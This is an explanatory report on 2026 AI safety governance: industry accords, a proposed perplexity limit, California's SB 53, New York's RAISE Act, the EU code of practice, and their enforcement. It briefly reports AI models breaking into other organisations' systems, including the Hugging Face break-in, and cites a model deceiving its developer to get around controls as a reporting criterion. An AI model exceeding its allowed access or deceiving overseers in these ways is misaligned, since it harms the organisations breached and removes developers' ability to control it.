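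Agreeing on how to test a model carries much less antitrust risk, since courts usually recognise that technical standards benefit customers. But the companies must still set the standard fairly. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The Supreme Court later held that their influence on public safety codes did not protect them from an antitrust suit. AI developers would take a similar risk if they used a safety test to shut out a rival, or agreed not to deal with companies that refused to join.

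The legal risk therefore rises with the need for enforcement, and is smallest for shared tests and largest for delays and penalties. Government supervision would reduce this risk. Courts have generally not applied antitrust law to conduct that the SEC closely supervises, which is one reason brokers can discipline each other through FINRA. The developers probably lost some of that protection when they lost federal oversight.

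### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Five days after The Information reported the plan for the authority, President Trump and six companies signed a different agreement. The signatories on 29 September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document has two names in press reports, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the second of which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four points:

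- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

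The agreement improves on a pre-release review in one respect, because it covers the training and testing during which several of the year's accidents happened. It also includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the standards body or the warnings behind it only two weeks earlier. The two companies may have found it easy to sign because it gave no competitor power over their models and did not require anyone to delay a release.

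The accord also lacks a common measure for judging companies' controls. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, but until they settle on them, two auditors could approve very different controls. An audit can also confirm that a company has a system for finding problems without showing that its models are safe. When American chemical makers introduced compulsory audits of this kind, researchers found no discernible effect on pollution or accidents.

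Nobody announced any way to enforce the agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump said he was not sending in outsiders because the models are very complex. The nuclear institute handled the same difficulty by borrowing experts from other utilities, but AI companies would be more reluctant than utilities to show their work to a rival's staff.

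Opinions of the accord depended largely on what people expected to follow it. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only regulation, legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

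| | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as planned | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | up to 30 days before each release, but none for making the review compulsory | launch by early 2027 | none announced |
| Measure | benchmarks, updated perhaps every three months | testing standards, still to be written | none yet |
| Inspector | the new body, with federal agencies and laboratories | auditors certified by the authority | an outside auditor or evaluator |
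| Cost of staying out | eventually, the American market | not set out | none beyond embarrassment |

Hassabis's plan is the only one of the three with serious consequences for developers that stay out, and it depends on a law or at least firm government support. That support looked unlikely in the autumn. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

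Lawsuits could make it expensive for developers to ignore a common standard. OpenAI was facing a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If courts began to treat a common standard as evidence of reasonable care, a developer that ignored it would find such cases harder to defend. Insurers and investors might then require developers to follow it, as the nuclear utilities' insurer in effect requires utilities to belong to their industry's institute.

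Many developers train their models on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could refuse to sell to companies that fail an audit. The accord's four points do not include this measure. Nvidia would lose money by refusing sales, and Google could still train models on its own chips.

Another attempt at common rules, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in December.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, and that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub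 Pachocki.

A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the loss, which developers already track while they train a model.

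Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. It takes little computation and usually improves smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, so a limit could be set in advance. Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative when models get nearly everything right, which the Council on Foreign Relations piece lists among the unsolved problems of measurement. An inspector could also keep the test passage secret, provided the developer let the inspector see the model's probabilities.

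But companies must first agree on how to calculate the loss and which passage to use. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-character passage the same probability, *e*⁻³⁰⁰, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 300/250 = 1.2 and a perplexity of about 3.3, while the second has a loss of 1.5 and a perplexity of about 4.5, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. The choice of passage is harder to settle, because a model trained mainly on computer code will do better on code than on novels.

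It is also unclear how perplexity relates to human ability. Language models have predicted the next token better than people for years, including models that were clearly worse than people at most other things. Someone would still have to decide what perplexity corresponds to a dangerous level of skill in a field such as biology.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

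The last objection is probably the most serious. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. The second stage can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore put its computing power into reinforcement learning and keep making its model more capable without changing its perplexity. A perplexity limit might still be useful alongside direct tests of dangerous skills, since a developer would have to get around both.

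The exchange was nonetheless more promising than most disputes between rival standards. Both companies want to compare their models, neither earns royalties on a measure, and Anthropic released figures before any agreement. If the measure were only for comparison, the companies might settle on one in a meeting. Once a limit depends on it, the choice also determines which company has to stop first. A developer that relies heavily on text prediction would reach a perplexity limit early, while one that relies more on reinforcement learning would reach it later or not at all.

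## Laws that require AI safety frameworks

None of the 2026 agreements imposed a legal duty on developers. By then, however, California already required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York and the European Union had passed similar laws. Legislators mostly required what companies were already doing. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as good practice, but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

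### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics. These include how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law limits the framework to catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. It does not set the thresholds or specify what a developer must do when a model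 reaches one. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, but a developer that never used any could apparently say so and still comply.

The developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers or violations.

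Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A break-in that hurt nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

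The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Late amendments removed some incidents that had caused no harm from the reporting requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information, but they face no fine under this part of the law if they don't.

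New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

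Davis Polk, another law firm, describes the main differences. New York's law allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and it has no whistleblower protections. It also creates an office, funded by the large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets the department write regulations. New York could therefore make some requirements more specific without passing another law.

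The New York legislature also dropped outside audits from its bill. Illinois kept them in a similar bill, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, lists SB 315 as recently approved.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties for AI providers and leaves the details to a voluntary code. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and to any others that the Commission's AI Office designates. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later.

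Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories and other companies have the same legal duties under the EU AI Act, but signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while other companies must prove it another way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

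The 2009 agreement on phone chargers was also voluntary, but a company that withdrew from it had no remaining duty. A company that does not sign the AI code gives up a convenient way to comply with the law but is still bound by it.

About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025). Meta declined, arguing that the code restricts innovation. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

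The safety chapter is stricter than the American state laws in some respects. It requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. It also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen under the five-day rule if the code applied to it.

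| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | above 10²⁶ operations | above 10²⁶ operations | at least 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | above $500 million | above $500 million | none |
| Safety framework | publish and follow | publish and follow | adopt under the code, or prove compliance another way |
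| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

The European and Californian fines differ far more than the table shows. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in spring 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. A company of that size takes in the maximum Californian fine of $1 million about every 26 minutes, while a European fine of 3% of its turnover would be nearly $600 million. In the invented example of two developers deciding whether to wait for testing, a penalty had to exceed $80 million to change their choice. A large European fine could exceed that, but a single Californian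 one could not.

### Frameworks before and after the deadlines

The laws do not seem to have made many developers publish their first framework. Twelve companies had one in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in mid-2026. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had a framework, and all five were among the original twelve. The other four, Mistral and three Chinese companies, still had not published a full one.

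Those four did not necessarily break the law. Some may have too little revenue for SB 53 to apply, or may not have trained a large enough model. Mistral had signed the European code, but the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the EU could impose fines.

The laws probably had more effect on companies that already had something to publish. The institute found that all five had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. xAI's first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders. The company published a more complete version that August, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments and in the same month that the European duties began. Meta described its risks in more detail even though it had refused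 to sign the code. Google DeepMind added the risks of using models internally, which SB 53 requires frameworks to cover.

The timing is only suggestive evidence of a law's effect, because companies were also responding to more capable models and to each other. A simple before-and-after comparison can also miss part of the effect, since companies may act before the deadline, as New Zealand's shops did when they went metric.

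Fuller frameworks were not always stricter. The institute complained that they had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Four of the five companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. SB 53 did not prevent this because it requires companies to have a plan for catastrophic risk, but the plan does not have to include a pause.

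### A separate document for the law

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, which requires the company to follow the framework. Anthropic kept its better-known and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that it can revise freely. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them.

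SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, so every specific promise in the legal document creates another way to break the law. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If a developer had to put all its safety plans in one binding document, it might remove the most ambitious ones, and the public would then know less about what it intended to do.

The drawback is that the law does not directly enforce the promises that matter most. For example, Anthropic's offer to delay a dangerous model if its competitors are equally careful is in its voluntary policy. Competitors would have more reason to believe such an offer if the Attorney General could enforce it. In a coordination problem, that assurance might be enough to make them adopt similar safeguards.

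Having separate documents probably made less difference when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Even if the old policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic could have changed it by publishing a justification within 30 days, and it published its reasons anyway. SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary policy, because it bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

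### Enforcement and alleged breaches

Two of the three disputes that Gallagher describes arose after SB 53 took effect. One was over the safeguards on OpenAI's coding model, and the other was over the testing of Google's Deep Think upgrade.

OpenAI argued in its defence that its rule was ambiguous. SB 53 excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it makes no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. If OpenAI's critics are right about the wording, and the rule was part of the framework OpenAI used to comply with SB 53, the company may have broken the law. Only a case brought by the Attorney General could settle that, and by then customers would already be using the model.

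The European AI Office quickly began to use its new powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler wrote that the office had been very cooperative until then but now expected them to have their documents ready. In September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

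The main test concerns the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which is based on a Euronews report, the AI Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them formal questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

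Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or slip into January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. The EU was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models offered on the European market, while the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The AI Office also has limited staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

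### The case against mandates

Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, so a law might make developers keep using a poor method. The 10²⁶ threshold, which is based on how much computation went into a model, shows how this can happen. Computation is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is, but California and New York copied the threshold from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

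It is also hard for outsiders to check which models exceed the threshold. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI knew of only three models above it in May 2026, made by OpenAI and xAI, and about fifteen between it and the European threshold. None of the three was Anthropic's, yet Anthropic had published a compliance framework, so the public estimates may well be incomplete.

SB 53's supporters reply that the law leaves the difficult technical choices to developers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, considers this arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. A company can replace an outdated test within weeks if it explains the change. California's technology department must also recommend whether to update the law's definitions, by January 2027 and every year after that. The EU can designate a dangerous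 model even if it falls below the EU's threshold.

But a law that lets companies choose their own standards also lets them choose weak ones. Gallagher argues that developers will converge on the weakest rules they can get away with. Auditors alone would not solve this, because a company could write a framework that is easy to follow and pass an audit against it. Responsible Care's pollution code had a similar weakness.

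A mandate can be useful even if it doesn't set a high standard. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and a legal duty to keep a promise makes the promise more credible. This helps with a coordination problem, because developers that are willing to be careful can trust each other more. To solve a social dilemma, the law would have to require the same burdensome precaution from all developers.

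Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed one way to set a higher standard without writing the tests into law. The government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. The government would have to supervise these bodies closely, or they might compete for customers by being lenient.

Opponents also worry that mandates favour incumbents, a complaint Cohere's Aidan Gomez made about the planned standards body. CSIS notes that the same few developers advised legislators on nearly all these laws. Most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which addresses much of this concern. But a start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a very powerful model and still avoid those duties. The European law doesn't exempt such start-ups, so smaller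 companies have more reason to complain about it.

Finally, some developers are beyond the law's reach. The EU can regulate a foreign company that offers its model to Europeans, as it did with phone makers. It has much less control over a company that stays out of the European market, or over copies of a model that anyone can download. If a mandate slows only the developers it covers, customers may move to less careful ones. This objection is strong against long compulsory delays but weak against SB 53, because publishing a framework is only a small burden for a large developer.

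### Amodei's proposals and the federal impasse

In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

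These proposals go well beyond SB 53. A compulsory wait would address the social dilemma directly, because a developer's rivals under the same law would face the same wait. Evaluators inside the company could also find problems that a published framework would not reveal. The proposals would do less about competitors abroad, unless other governments adopted similar rules.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). That may be a fair objection to the testing requirements, but the waiting period would hurt the leading developers most, because they are the most likely to build a much stronger model first and their rivals would have time to catch up.

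Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In October, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) set out a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, for federal safety standards and an independent audit before release. The Trump administration also wants a national law, but mainly to replace state laws. Its March 2026 recommendations proposed overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher.

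Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group in April, and the model proved able to find thousands of software flaws. A White House adviser then said officials were studying an order that would require developers to prove such models safe before release. The order issued in June only created a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to CSIS.

State laws therefore remain the main American mandates, but their future is uncertain. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in 2025 Congress dropped a proposal to ban such laws for ten years, but Congress or a court could still override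 them. A developer that expects the laws to be overridden has less reason to spend heavily on compliance, just as American states had less reason to prepare for metric highways once they doubted the deadline.
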